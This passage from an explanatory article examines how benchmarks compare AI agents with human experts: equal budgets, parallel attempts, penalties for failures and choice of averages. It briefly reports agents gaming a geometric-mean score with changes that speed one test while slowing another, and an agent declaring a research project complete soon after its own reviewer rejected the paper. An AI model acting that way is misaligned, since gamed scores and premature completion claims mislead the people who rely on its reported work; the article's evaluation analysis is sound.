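Based on the time each task took, both agents would have finished all ten tasks within a 2-hour limit, and the experts would have finished none. The experts would have finished two by 8 hours, seven by 20 hours and all ten by 35 hours. If a model that needs rebuilding counts as a failure, GPT-5.4 had eight successes within 2 hours. The experts had finished only eight tasks by hour 21, so they could not have moved ahead before hour 35, when they reached nine successes. The experts' average score was higher, but a client would have to wait a long time to benefit from it.

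This calculation assumes that more time would not have helped the agents. They might have corrected some errors or introduced new ones. In *OWE-Bench*, some agents designing an aircraft kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

### What counts as equal time?

Ten copies of an AI system can work at the same time for an hour and produce ten attempts. Whether this counts as one hour or ten makes a large difference. If all the attempts are independent, equally good on average and never tie, each is equally likely to be the best. The best of n attempts therefore beats the best of m others with probability n / (n + m), so the best of ten beats a single attempt 10 times in 11.

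That advantage is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is best. Automatic tests make this easy for a program, but choosing among ten legal opinions may take a lawyer longer than writing one. The formula also compares the system only with itself. If a task is beyond the system's ability, all ten copies may fail.

Ten one-hour runs also aren't equivalent to one ten-hour run. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from earlier results, while more computers allow only more experiments per round. Some steps also have to be done in sequence. Maher and colleagues cite computer scientist Gene Amdahl's 1967 observation that such steps limit the gain from adding processors. If a tenth of a job can't be split among copies, adding more copies can't make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

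Evidence on whether it helps to split a fixed amount of AI work into shorter runs is mixed. In *OWE-Bench*, halving the time lowered the score by 9.7 points, and taking the better of two half-length runs recovered only 4.0 of those points. The two short runs did not beat the long one on any task. But Liu and colleagues found that three medium-length sessions did better on a packing puzzle than either one long session or ten short ones with the same total budget. The gain over one long session was 264 points on the Elo rating scale, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. Testers who allow only one long run may therefore underestimate what an AI system can do with the same resources.

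The horizontal axis of a cumulative profile can show clock time, labour, computing or money, and each suits a different question. Clock time matters to someone with a deadline, but it includes the hours a contestant sleeps and doesn't show whether one copy of an AI was running or a thousand. Hours of labour show how much human work a system could save, provided they include checking the results. Krumdick and colleagues report that experts spent more than 50 hours grading the work on their ten tasks, or over an hour and a half for each of the 30 financial models. That is longer than the agents took on average to build one. Grading for research is more thorough than most office reviews, but the saving in labour is still clearly smaller than one would estimate from the agents' running times alone.

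Comparing experts and models by the computing they use makes sense when chips are scarce, as in AI research, but it leaves out the cost of the person or model doing the work. Jaffe and Sherburn's computing budget, for example, didn't cover the computing that a model used to think. A comparison in dollars can include all of these costs. An average expert run cost $9,123, including salaries, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. A laboratory could pay for about 32 attempts by the model for the price of one expert attempt.

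Comparing by cost instead of time can reverse a result. In the invented example, the expert takes the lead at 4 hours. Suppose that the expert costs $100 an hour and the AI system $10. The AI system then solves four tasks for at most $60 each and stays ahead until the budget reaches $400 per task, when the expert ties with it. The expert takes the lead only at $500. A drop in the price of AI would change this comparison even if the system's abilities stayed the same.

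### Equal budgets or normal working conditions?

Equal budgets make it easier to tell skill from resources. If an AI system gets 80 hours and an expert gets 8, the system may do better only because it had more time. Equal budgets also make a test easier to repeat. But budgets can be equal in only one respect at a time, as the costs of $282 and $9,123 show, and the two sides may not use them equally. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long projects in which the agents could check their remaining budgets at any time. Both projects spent less than half of their money for AI use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

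A client learns more when each side works as it normally would. An employer choosing between an analyst and an AI agent wants to know what each would deliver, when and at what cost. A financial model that an expert had to abandon after one hour would help little with that choice. But when each side sets its own pace, time and quality vary together. The experts in *FrontierFinance* took about 19 times as long as GPT-5.4 and scored about six points higher, but nobody knows how they would have scored in half the time.

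*Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of agents on open scientific problems, compared runs of different natural lengths and found no evidence that longer runs produced better work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, and one of the lower scores. But the slowest agents also tended to be weaker, so the result doesn't show how a different time limit would affect any one agent.

Testing people and AI agents with equal budgets at several levels gives better evidence about ability, because it shows whether their ranking changes with the budget. Results under normal working conditions matter more when deciding whom to hire. Testers can collect much of the evidence for both purposes by letting each side work until it would normally stop, saving the work at regular intervals, and recording the hours and cost. They also need some attempts with a short limit announced in advance,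 since people and AI agents may plan differently when they know they have less time.

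## How should failures be counted?

In the invented example, whether the AI system or the expert looks better depends on how testers count one failure. The AI system fails task 5, which the expert finishes in 5 hours. If testers drop that task, the AI system needs 8.6 hours for the other four and the expert needs 11. If they keep it, the expert needs 16 hours in all, and the AI system's total depends on the time they enter for the failed task.

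| Rule for task 5 | AI system (hours) | Expert (hours) | AI time divided by expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | 8.6 | 11 | 0.78 |
| Count the 8-hour limit once | 16.6 | 16 | 1.04 |
| Count the limit twice | 24.6 | 16 | 1.54 |
| Count the limit ten times | 88.6 | 16 | 5.54 |
| Let the expert take over after 8 hours | 21.6 | 16 | 1.35 |

Depending on the rule for counting failures, the same runs could therefore show that AI is faster than the expert, about as fast, or takes more than five times as long. Readers can't always tell which rule was used. Dolan and Moré observed that most researchers reported the number of failures only in a footnote or a separate table.

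### What each rule rewards

Dropping failures rewards a solver for giving up on hard tasks. A system that solved only task 1, in six minutes, would have a mean speedup of 10, compared with 4.2 for the AI system that solves four tasks. Dropping failures can also make a solver look slower for solving a hard task. Solving task 5 raises the expert's mean time from 2.75 hours on the first four tasks to 3.2 hours on all five.

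Some researchers keep only the tasks that every solver finishes. This compares all solvers on the same tasks, but the weakest solver largely determines which tasks count. If a third solver is added and fails task 4, only tasks 1 to 3 remain. The AI system needs 2.6 hours on these and the expert needs 7, so the AI system's advantage over the expert grows from 1.3 times to 2.7 times, although neither one's results have changed.

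Counting the limit once treats a failure like a success at the last moment. Penalised average time, or PAR-k, makes failures more expensive by counting each one as k times the limit:

PAR-k = (total time on solved tasks + k × time limit × number of failures) / number of tasks

For the AI system, this gives 3.32 hours with k = 1, 4.92 with k = 2 and 17.72 with k = 10. The expert has no failures, so the expert's score stays at 3.2 hours. PAR-2 is common in contests for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a logical formula can be true. SMT-COMP, a contest for programs that handle a richer kind of formula, also uses it. Under its 2026 rules, an entry built on someone else's solver can win a division only if it improves on the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%. Researchers who select or tune algorithms automatically often use PAR-10.

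A higher k gives more weight to reliability relative to speed. With an 8-hour limit, turning a failure into a success removes at least 8 hours from the total under PAR-2 and at least 72 hours under PAR-10. The AI system's one failure makes up 80 of its 88.6 hours under PAR-10, so the score is close to a simple count of failures.

If the task is to speed up an existing program, the user can keep the old version when an attempt fails. The code-optimisation benchmark SWE-fficiency therefore counts a failed attempt as a speedup of 1, meaning no change. This rule encourages solvers to take risks, because they lose only the possible improvement if they fail. It makes sense if someone will catch the failure before the new program goes into use. Most professional work has no old version to keep, and the fallback is a person, as in the last row of the table.

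A performance profile assigns each failure an infinite ratio, so nobody has to choose a penalty for failing. Readers decide how to weigh speed against reliability, but they get a curve instead of a single number.

### Costs measured only on solved tasks

*Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with experts on EfficientOpt, a benchmark of 561 planning problems such as routing vehicles or allocating staff. For each problem, a model writes a program that expresses it as equations for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package. Li and colleagues also prepared two reference programs for each problem. The ordinary one uses a conventional set of equations, and the expert one applies a technique chosen to suit the problem. The comparison measures how long the finished programs take to run, not how long they took to write.

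On the tasks they solved, all 11 models wrote programs that took less Gurobi time than the ordinary references (0.46 to 0.66 times as much) but more than the expert references (1.49 to 2.03 times as much). The models differed much more in the share of tasks they solved, which ranged from 37.1% to 91.3%. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Solver time relative to expert | Mean solver time, own solved tasks (seconds) | Mean solver time, 47 shared tasks (seconds) |
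|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 1.68 | 198 | 77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.7% | 1.79 | 209 | 197 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 1.49 | 178 | 130 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.5% | 1.68 | 151 | 172 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55.8% | 2.03 | 247 | 125 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37.1% | 1.83 | 214 | 135 |

The ratios to the expert can't be used to rank the models, because each model's ratio leaves out the tasks it failed and so covers a different set of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 both have a ratio of 1.68, but Gemini solved 122 more tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus appears almost as efficient as GPT-5.5, but its ratio covers fewer than half as many tasks.

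In EfficientOpt, this rule may make weaker models look worse, even though it leaves out the hard tasks they fail. On the 47 tasks that all 11 models solved, the models' programs typically took 2.82 times as long as the expert's, compared with 1.64 times on the other tasks that at least one model solved. Those 47 tasks make up about 23% of the tasks used to calculate Qwen 3.6 Plus's ratio, but only 9% of those used for Gemini's. The ratio for Qwen, the weaker model, therefore depends more on tasks where AI programs are especially slow. Without results for each task, readers couldn't tell whether the rule favors weaker or stronger models.

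The 47 shared tasks allow a direct comparison, which changes the order. GLM-5.1 has the lowest mean solver time of the 11 models on its own solved tasks, but only the eighth lowest on the shared ones. Qwen 3 32B goes from slowest to third fastest. But the shared tasks are only 8.4% of the benchmark and differ from the rest, as the ratio of 2.82 shows. The comparison also leaves out the other 465 tasks Gemini solved. The averages may also depend on very few runs. On each model's own solved tasks, the slowest tenth of runs used 68 to 76% of its solver time. If the shared tasks are similar, about five of them largely determine each mean.

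Comparing models two at a time, on the tasks both solved, is a reasonable compromise. This leaves between 126 and 420 tasks per pair, though the set of tasks differs from pair to pair.

The comparison also depends on which steps are timed. Gurobi's time excludes the time a program spends preparing the equations. When Li and colleagues included this model-building time, the faster program became the slower one in 357 of 4,148 comparisons (8.6%) between the AI program and the expert's. The change favoured the AI program in 235 cases and the expert's in 122. The final gap was at least 10 seconds in 160 of these cases, so many were not near-ties. A performance ratio would be just as sensitive to which steps are timed, whatever rule it used for failures.

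### How a fixed penalty affects a ranking

*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on writing GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. It scores each of the 26 tasks by the agent's speedup over a baseline program and gives a failure a score of 0.5. It then combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a failure on one task cancels a twofold speedup on another.

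The published scores can be used to calculate what other rules for counting failures would have given. In the table below, the 0.5 column shows the published results for agents that worked without expert advice. The other columns are calculated from those results and the number of tasks solved. The last column uses 0.056, the average score for the plain PyTorch code that agents received as a reference, so it approximates the result if agents fell back to that code when they failed.

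| Model | Solved (of 26) | Failures dropped | Failure = 1 | Failure = 0.5 | Failure = 0.056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 1.45 | 1.35 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 1.35 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 0.83 |

GLM-5.3 ranks first of these four if failures are dropped, second if they count as matching the baseline, third under the published rule, and last if users have to go back to the PyTorch code. The rule for counting failures doesn't affect how solvers that complete every task compare with each other. No penalty for failure could change GPT-6 Astra's lead over the expert programs, 2.68 to 2.33, because it solved all 26 tasks.

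### A penalty expresses a preference

The right penalty for a failure depends on what a solution is worth and how long someone can wait for it. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) begins with an example of two algorithms and 100 problems. Algorithm A solves 99 problems in a second each, then works on the last for 10 days without solving it. Algorithm B works on each problem for 10 days and solves none.

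Almost anyone would prefer A, but B might have the lower average time to a solution. If A needs 100 years for its last problem, its average is about a year. If B was about to finish each problem when the runs stopped, its average is just over 10 days. The average is misleading here because nobody would wait 100 years. Once the user has given up and done something else, further delay makes no difference.

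Graham and colleagues set out six conditions that reasonable preferences should meet. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, a faster solution should never be worse than a slower one, and solving a problem should be better than failing. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet all six conditions will rank algorithms by giving each run a value and averaging the values. The value is highest for an instant solution, never rises as the run takes longer, and reaches its minimum at the time limit.

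A choice between gambles shows how much a delay lowers the value of a result. Suppose a client considers a result after 3 hours as good as a 70% chance of an instant result and a 30% chance of waiting the full 8 hours for nothing. If an instant result has a value of 1 and waiting 8 hours for nothing has a value of 0, the 3-hour result has a value of 0.7.

Three clients with different preferences would score the invented example as follows, counting the failure on task 5 as 0.

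| What the client values | AI system | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Any result within 8 hours is equally good | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The deadline could fall at any moment in the 8 hours, with equal probability | 0.585 | 0.600 |
| A result has full value for one hour, then loses half its value each time the wait doubles | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The expert wins clearly for the first client and narrowly for the second, but the AI system wins for the third. For the third client it hardly matters whether the AI system would eventually have finished task 5, because a result after 8 hours is worth at most an eighth of an instant one.

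The theory also shows what PAR-k assumes about money. Suppose a solution is worth v dollars, running a solver costs c dollars an hour and the time limit is L hours. A success after t hours earns v − ct, and a failure loses cL. Subtracting v from both outcomes doesn't change the ranking, and leaves −ct for a success and −(cL + v) for a failure. A failure therefore counts as k time limits when

v = (k − 1) × c × L

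Graham and colleagues point out that someone who pays by the hour and counts each failure as one time limit (k = 1) implies that a solution has no value (v = 0), which they call ridiculous. By the same formula, PAR-2 assumes that a solution is worth the cost of running the solver for the full time limit, and PAR-10 assumes nine times as much. If the AI system costs $10 an hour, those values are $80 and $720. A client who would otherwise pay an expert $500 for task 5 should use a k of 7.25.

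Counting a failure as one full time limit is still sensible for the second client, whose deadline is uncertain and who may have to stop at any moment. For this client, the value of a result falls steadily to zero over the 8 hours, so the rule gives exactly the same ranking as the client's preferences. It is a poor fit for a client who pays by the hour.

PAR-k is also odd in that a longer limit can improve a solver's score when k is above 1. If the AI system would finish task 5 in 9 hours, raising the limit from 8 to 10 hours cuts its PAR-10 total from 88.6 hours to 17.6, even though its performance is the same and the client waits an hour longer.

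These choices have affected real rankings. When Graham and colleagues rescored one track of the 2021 SAT Competition with several sets of preferences, each set produced a different top three. They also compared 972 versions of a SAT solver on 20,118 problems and found that the best version for one set of preferences could achieve as little as 63% of the value available under another. A developer who tunes an AI system to a benchmark's penalty for failures could serve customers with other priorities just as badly.

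### Failures that are not alike

The main theory assumes that a solver either returns a correct solution or keeps running. AI systems and people also give wrong answers, decline tasks and give up, and these failures have different consequences. Suppose the expert takes over task 5 whenever someone notices that the AI system has failed.

| What the AI system does on task 5 | Total hours of work on the five tasks |
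|---|---|
| Declines it at once | 13.6 |
| Gives a wrong answer after 3 hours, which the client spots immediately | 16.6 |
| Is still working after 8 hours | 21.6 |
| Gives a wrong answer after 3 hours, which nobody notices | 11.6, with one result wrong |

PAR-2 assigns the AI system 24.6 hours in every case. Yet if the system refuses immediately, it and the expert together finish sooner than the expert alone, who needs 16 hours. The unnoticed error has the lowest total time but may do the most damage.

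Wrong answers that look right are common enough to affect rankings. In EfficientOpt, Gurobi reported an optimal solution for 4,602 AI programs, but 338 of them gave the wrong value, too many for a user to rely on that report. This can happen because Gurobi solves only the equations it receives, and a program may have left out a requirement. Wrong values made up about 2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparently optimal results and 15% of Qwen 3.6 Plus's. Claude Opus 4.6 had more apparently optimal results than GPT-5.5 (478 to 470) but fewer correct ones (442 to 447).

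Checking for such errors also takes time. Nesta, a British innovation charity that has tested AI agents on its own data analysis, warns that confident wrong answers can spread, and that checking takes longer for a team that hasn't worked through the problem itself. A benchmark can account for these problems by deducting marks for a wrong answer and giving zero for no answer.

Refusals need a separate count, because they matter to a customer but don't show that the model can't do the task. The same is true of safety stops, in which a filter outside the model halts the attempt. A safety team that wants to know what the model could do without safeguards should not treat either as evidence of inability.

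A solver may also produce the right output in a forbidden way. D2K-Bench counts a kernel as incorrect if it breaks the rules, for example by calling an existing implementation. This makes sense because the benchmark tests whether agents can write the kernel themselves.

Faults in the testing equipment aren't evidence about the solver, so testers usually repeat the run. Dolan and Moré reran a problem whenever a solver's computing time and the time on the clock differed by more than 10%, a sign that something else had slowed the machine. Testers should set such a rule in advance and apply it to every solver. If they look for faults only after an AI system fails, they will discard some of its failures but still count similar failures by experts.

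It is also unclear how to count questions that an expert declines to answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), an expert with eight years' experience with a water-chemistry simulator attempted 75 multiple-choice questions. The expert got 60 right and 2 wrong, and on the other 13 chose an option meaning that no answer matched or that the answer was unknown. The expert's accuracy is 80% if those 13 count as failures and 97% if they are excluded.

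For each of the 13 cases, the expert recorded either the value obtained or the information that seemed to be missing. The study attributes them to simulations set up differently than intended. Some may also reflect unclear questions, in which case declining was the most accurate response. Scoring them as ordinary errors would set the expert baseline too low.

### Consistency and the size of errors

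Some wrong answers are much further from the truth than others. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured this using a statistics competition from 2016. Nine teams of PhD-level statisticians had each written a program, without seeing the data, to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 artificial datasets. The organisers knew the true effects because they had generated the data. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, and collected 20 separate programs.

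Three of the 20 programs failed to run. Eight had errors about as large as those of mid-ranking human entries, though none matched the best human entries. These eight programs' uncertainty ranges were wider than those of most human entries but contained the true effect less often. Another four did worse. The remaining five had typical errors of 3.07, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations (a measure of how much the outcome varies). An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is considered large.

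Perrett and colleagues' error figures exclude the three programs that didn't run. Excluding them raises the share of programs that performed competitively from 40% of all 20 to 47% of the 17 that ran. The mean error of those 17 is about 19 billion standard deviations, almost all of it from two programs, so an average would be useless here.

A smaller error can be more dangerous than a huge one, because any statistician would reject an estimate that is off by billions of standard deviations but might accept one that is less wrong. A few datasets can also make the average error enormous, since the measure squares each error before averaging. To judge the risk, readers would need to know how many estimates were badly wrong and how many of those a competent reviewer would miss.

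The study's evidence on consistency is stronger. The human entries' typical errors varied by only 0.029 standard deviations, although the teams used many different methods. The AI programs' errors varied by 709, even without the two largest. The five worst programs all used the same family of methods, which the model had coded from scratch and made mistakes in. The eight competitive programs used a ready-made software package, so telling the model to use that package might have prevented the worst failures.

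The comparison is somewhat uneven, because each human team chose what to submit, while every program the AI system wrote counted. A team that wrote a poor program and withdrew would not appear among the nine entries. The fairest comparison would let the AI system write several programs, test them on its own data and submit one.

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) also supports repeating AI runs. It reports 480 attempts at data analysis by six models, with ten attempts for each combination of model, prompt and settings. Results varied considerably even when the set-up was identical. The study separately assessed whether each attempt finished, whether its analysis was valid and whether its results agreed with those of other attempts. With these three measures, a client can distinguish a system that often crashes from one that always finishes but gives a different answer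 each time.

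## Which average should be used, and when will one number do?

In the invented example, the AI system and the expert both solve four tasks. Depending on the average used to summarize those eight solution times, the AI system is 4.17, 2.70, 1.70 or 1.28 times as fast as the expert. This comparison leaves out task 5 for now, because the choice of average matters even without any failures.

The AI system's speedups are 10, 4, 2 and 0.67. In the formulas below, s₁ to sₙ are the speedups on n tasks.

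| Average | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 4.17 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 2.70 |
| Harmonic mean | n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) | 1.70 |
| Ratio of total times | total expert time / total AI time | 1.28 |

Unless all the speedups are equal, the arithmetic mean is always the highest of the three means and the harmonic mean the lowest.

### What each average measures

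The ratio of total times is the easiest to interpret. The expert needs 11 hours to do each of the four tasks once and the AI system needs 8.6, so a client with exactly this work would get it done 1.28 times as fast by using the AI system.

The harmonic mean applies to a client whose work would take the expert equal time on each kind of task. The AI system needs 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.5 hours to do what takes the expert one hour on each of the four kinds. It therefore does four hours of expert work in 2.35 hours, making it 1.70 times as fast as the expert overall.

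The arithmetic mean applies to a client who runs the AI system for equal time on each kind of task. In four hours, the system does work that would take the expert 10 + 4 + 2 + 0.67 = 16.67 hours, or 4.17 times as long. But that work consists of ten tasks like task 1, two like task 2, half of one like task 3 and a sixth of one like task 4. Few clients have most of their work in the area where the AI system is fastest, so this average usually overstates its speed relative to the expert.

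The geometric mean doesn't correspond to any fixed workload. The same relative change has the same effect on it, whichever task it occurs on. Halving the AI system's time on task 1 saves three minutes, and halving it on task 4 saves three hours, but either change raises the geometric mean from 2.70 to 3.21.

Comparisons of optimisation solvers often use a shifted geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very short tasks. The researcher adds a fixed amount s to every time, takes the geometric mean and subtracts s again:

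shifted geometric mean = ((t₁ + s) × … × (tₙ + s))^(1/n) − s

With a shift of one hour, the expert's mean time is 2.50 hours and the AI system's is 1.43, a ratio of 1.75. With a ten-hour shift the ratio is 1.38, and with very large shifts it approaches 1.28, the ratio of total times. The shift therefore determines how much short tasks count.

### Forty years of argument

Computer engineers, who compare machines on mixed sets of test programs, have argued about these averages since at least 1986. That year, in *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace objected to a common practice of dividing each result by a reference machine's and taking the arithmetic mean of the ratios. They recommended the geometric mean instead.

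The arithmetic mean of ratios can make either of two computers look faster, depending on which is the reference. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook note, gives an example in which each computer appears 5.05 times as fast as the other when it is the reference. This result occurs if each computer is ten times as fast as the other on one of two programs, because the mean of 10 and 0.1 is 5.05. The geometric mean is 1 whichever computer is the reference.

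The same thing happens when AI is compared with an expert. The AI system's mean speedup over the expert is 4.17, but the expert's mean speedup over the AI system is 0.59, which would make the AI system only 1.70 times as fast. With the geometric mean, the AI system is 2.70 times as fast whichever way the speedup is calculated. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) recommends the geometric mean for a closely related property. The geometric mean of the speedups equals the ratio of the two solvers' geometric mean times.

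Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that this kind of consistency isn't enough. He considered one computer faster than another if it finished the same set of programs in less total time, and he tested each average against that standard. In his example, three computers run two programs of 100 million operations each.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
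|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (seconds) | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Program 2 (seconds) | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total time (seconds) | 1,001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations per second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Computer 1 takes 25 times as long as computer 3, yet its arithmetic mean speed is ten times computer 3's. Computers 1 and 2 have the same geometric mean, although one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total times. Smith also took an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper in which one processor had the longest weighted total time and the best geometric mean. He called the geometric mean "consistently wrong". To express results relative to a reference machine, he advised adding up the times before dividing.

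In his 2024 paper *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*, Lieven Eeckhout also argues against the geometric mean and calls for an "equal-work" or "equal-time" harmonic mean instead. The qualifiers matter because a harmonic mean always assumes something about how much of each task the workload contains.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which AI agents speed up software, combines the tests within each task with a harmonic mean because agents could game a geometric mean. The paper gives the example of a change that makes one test 1,000 times as fast and another ten times as slow. The speedups are 1,000 and 0.1, so their geometric mean is 10 and their harmonic mean is about 0.2. Shetty and colleagues found that agents do make changes of this sort.

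A harmonic mean with equal weights is accurate only if the tests originally took equal time. If both took a minute, the harmonic mean of 0.2 is right, because two minutes of work now take just over ten. If the test that became faster originally took 1,000 minutes and the other took one, the total falls from 1,001 minutes to 11. The work is then finished 91 times as fast, but the harmonic mean is still 0.2.

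Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, defends the geometric mean on different grounds from Fleming and Wallace. He argues that Smith and Eeckhout treat the test programs as if they ran back to back, so that a second saved on any program is worth the same. In SPEC, a standard set of programs for testing computers, one program takes 503 seconds on one machine and another takes 113, but nobody thinks the longer one is 4.5 times as important. He recommends asking what the user wants to improve and whether absolute or relative changes in it matter more. If relative changes matter more, he uses the geometric mean.

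A test program's length is a poor guide to its importance, but that alone doesn't justify using the geometric mean. One could also treat the programs as equally important by assuming that a user spends the same time on each, which leads to the harmonic mean. With the geometric mean, but not the harmonic mean, a tenfold slowdown on one task cancels a tenfold speedup on another, and many users wouldn't accept that trade.

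*Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), which compares how fast different correct bug fixes run, proposes using the harmonic mean for comparisons with a fixed expert reference and the geometric mean when either solution could be the reference. The study uses the geometric mean because the human fix in its data is just one of several solutions.

*Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) rejects all three means. It gives the example of a program that runs for three days and becomes 1.05 times as fast, and another that runs for three seconds and becomes 3 times as fast. The arithmetic mean is about 2, but the total time improves by a factor of only 1.05. This is a good objection to equal weights, though not to the harmonic mean itself. If each speedup has a weight w equal to its task's share of the original time, the weighted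 harmonic mean is

1 / (w₁/s₁ + … + wₙ/sₙ)

and this is the same as the ratio of total times. In the example it gives 1.05. In the comparison between the AI system and the expert, the weights are 1/11, 2/11, 4/11 and 4/11, and the result is 1.28.

The choice of average can change whether AI appears to help. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, constructs a case in which an AI tool slows people down on typical tasks but saves time on long ones. Tasks take 10.5% longer with the tool by the geometric mean of the time ratios and 20.9% longer by the arithmetic mean, yet total working time falls by 10.4%. Lijo also reanalysed METR's trial of experienced software developers who used early-2025 AI tools. The same 246 tasks showed a slowdown of 19%, the figure METR published, or 24%, depending on the summary statistic. Lijo prefers the ratio of total times because managers usually want to know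 how many hours a tool saves.

### How an AI agent can beat the expert on most tasks and score 0.148

A single score can hide how often an AI agent beats the expert. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a code-optimisation benchmark, reported that AI agents achieved less than 0.23 times the expert speedup. The highest-scoring agent scored 0.225 but beat the expert on 43% of tasks. Another agent beat the expert on 52% of tasks but scored only 0.148.

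The benchmark has 498 tasks from nine widely used Python libraries, including numpy and pandas. In each, an expert had already made part of the library faster. An agent gets the library as it was before that change, along with a slow program that uses it. The agent has three hours and up to 100 actions to make the program faster without breaking the library's existing tests. Its score on the task is the speedup ratio (SR):

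SR = agent's speedup / expert's speedup

If the expert made the program 5 times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, SR is 0.24. Both speedups are measured from the same original running time, so SR also equals the running time after the expert's change divided by the running time after the agent's.

The final score is the harmonic mean of all 498 SRs. Ma and colleagues chose this mean because Smith and Eeckhout recommend it for speedups. A failed attempt counts as a speedup of 1, so its SR is 1 divided by the expert's speedup. They also set a minimum SR of 0.001 per task to stop a few near-zero values from dominating the final score.

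The table shows four of the 15 models. They all date from 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

| Model | Faster than expert | Faster than original, not expert | Correct but slower than original | Failed tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 43% | 47% | 1% | 9% | 0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 32% | 4% | 18% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 34% | 3% | 11% | 0.148 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 36% | 3% | 14% | 0.102 |

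Claude 4.5 Opus has the highest score and the fewest wins of the four. The explanation lies in how a harmonic mean treats very low values. Suppose an agent exactly matches the expert on 99 tasks and scores 0.001 on one. Each of the 99 adds 1 to the sum in the formula, and the last task adds 1,000:

100 / (99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) = 0.091

The arithmetic mean of the same results is 0.990 and the geometric mean is 0.933. Even if the agent's programs ran ten times as fast as the expert's on the other 99 tasks, the score would rise only from 0.091 to 0.099. The floor of 0.001 limits how much one bad result can lower the score, but it is so low that one bad result can still determine the score.

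This effect is large in the published scores. GPT-5.2's score of 0.148 over 498 tasks means that the sum in the formula is about 3,365. It beat the expert on about 259 tasks, each of which adds less than 1, so more than half of the tasks contribute less than 8% of the sum. The other tasks determine almost the whole score. On those, its programs took on average 13 to 14 times as long to run as the expert's, compared with 7 to 8 times for Claude 4.5 Opus.

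The two models' sums differ by about 1,150, and one task at the floor adds 1,000 to a model's sum. If GPT-5.2 had a task at the floor and matched the expert on it in a second attempt, its score would rise to about 0.21. Ma and colleagues report that repeated timings change the scores by less than 0.5%, and conclude that differences in rank reflect real differences in ability. But each model had one attempt per task, and timing the same program again doesn't show how much an agent's work varies between attempts.

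The harmonic mean of SR also weights tasks as if a user spent equal time on each one after the expert had improved it. Suppose the expert makes one program 2 times as fast and another 1,000 times as fast, while an agent makes them 2 and 10 times as fast. The agent's ratios are 1 and 0.01, so its score is 0.02. But if each program originally took an hour, the expert reduces the total from 2 hours to 0.501 and the agent reduces it to 0.6, so the agent achieves 93% of the expert's saving. Experts' speedups do differ greatly in SWE-fficiency, where the largest speedup is about 249,000 times.

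Oddly, the rule for failures also gives a lower score to a correct change that slows the program down than to one that breaks the library's tests, unless both get the minimum score. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 18% of attempts were correct but slower than the original.

The score of 0.225 is still correct. It means that the agent's programs took, on average, about 4.4 times as long to run as the expert's, with any ratio above 1,000 counted as 1,000. This is useful to someone worried about missing very large improvements. But most readers would understand "0.23 times" to mean that the agent typically achieves a quarter of what an expert does, which the score doesn't show.

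### Two leaders on Accelerate Bench

In a more recent benchmark, the leading agent depends on which of two averages is used. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 32 tasks adapted from scientific software and supercomputing competitions, such as simulating the airflow around a wing. An agent has eight hours to make a working program faster. The benchmark compares the result with the original program and has no expert baseline.

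The main score is the average share of running time saved. A correct program that runs twice as fast scores 0.5, and one that runs ten times as fast scores 0.9. Programs that are incorrect or no faster score 0. Liu and colleagues also report the geometric mean speedup, in which those programs count as a speedup of 1.

Time saved and speedup have a simple relationship. On each task, the saving is 1 − 1/s, where s is the speedup. Averaging over the tasks gives

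mean saving = 1 − (mean of 1/s) = 1 − 1/(harmonic mean speedup)

and therefore

harmonic mean speedup = 1 / (1 − mean saving)

The score is therefore another form of the harmonic mean, and both give the same ranking of agents. The harmonic means below use this formula.

| Model | Mean time saved | Harmonic mean speedup | Geometric mean speedup | Tasks at least 2 times as fast |
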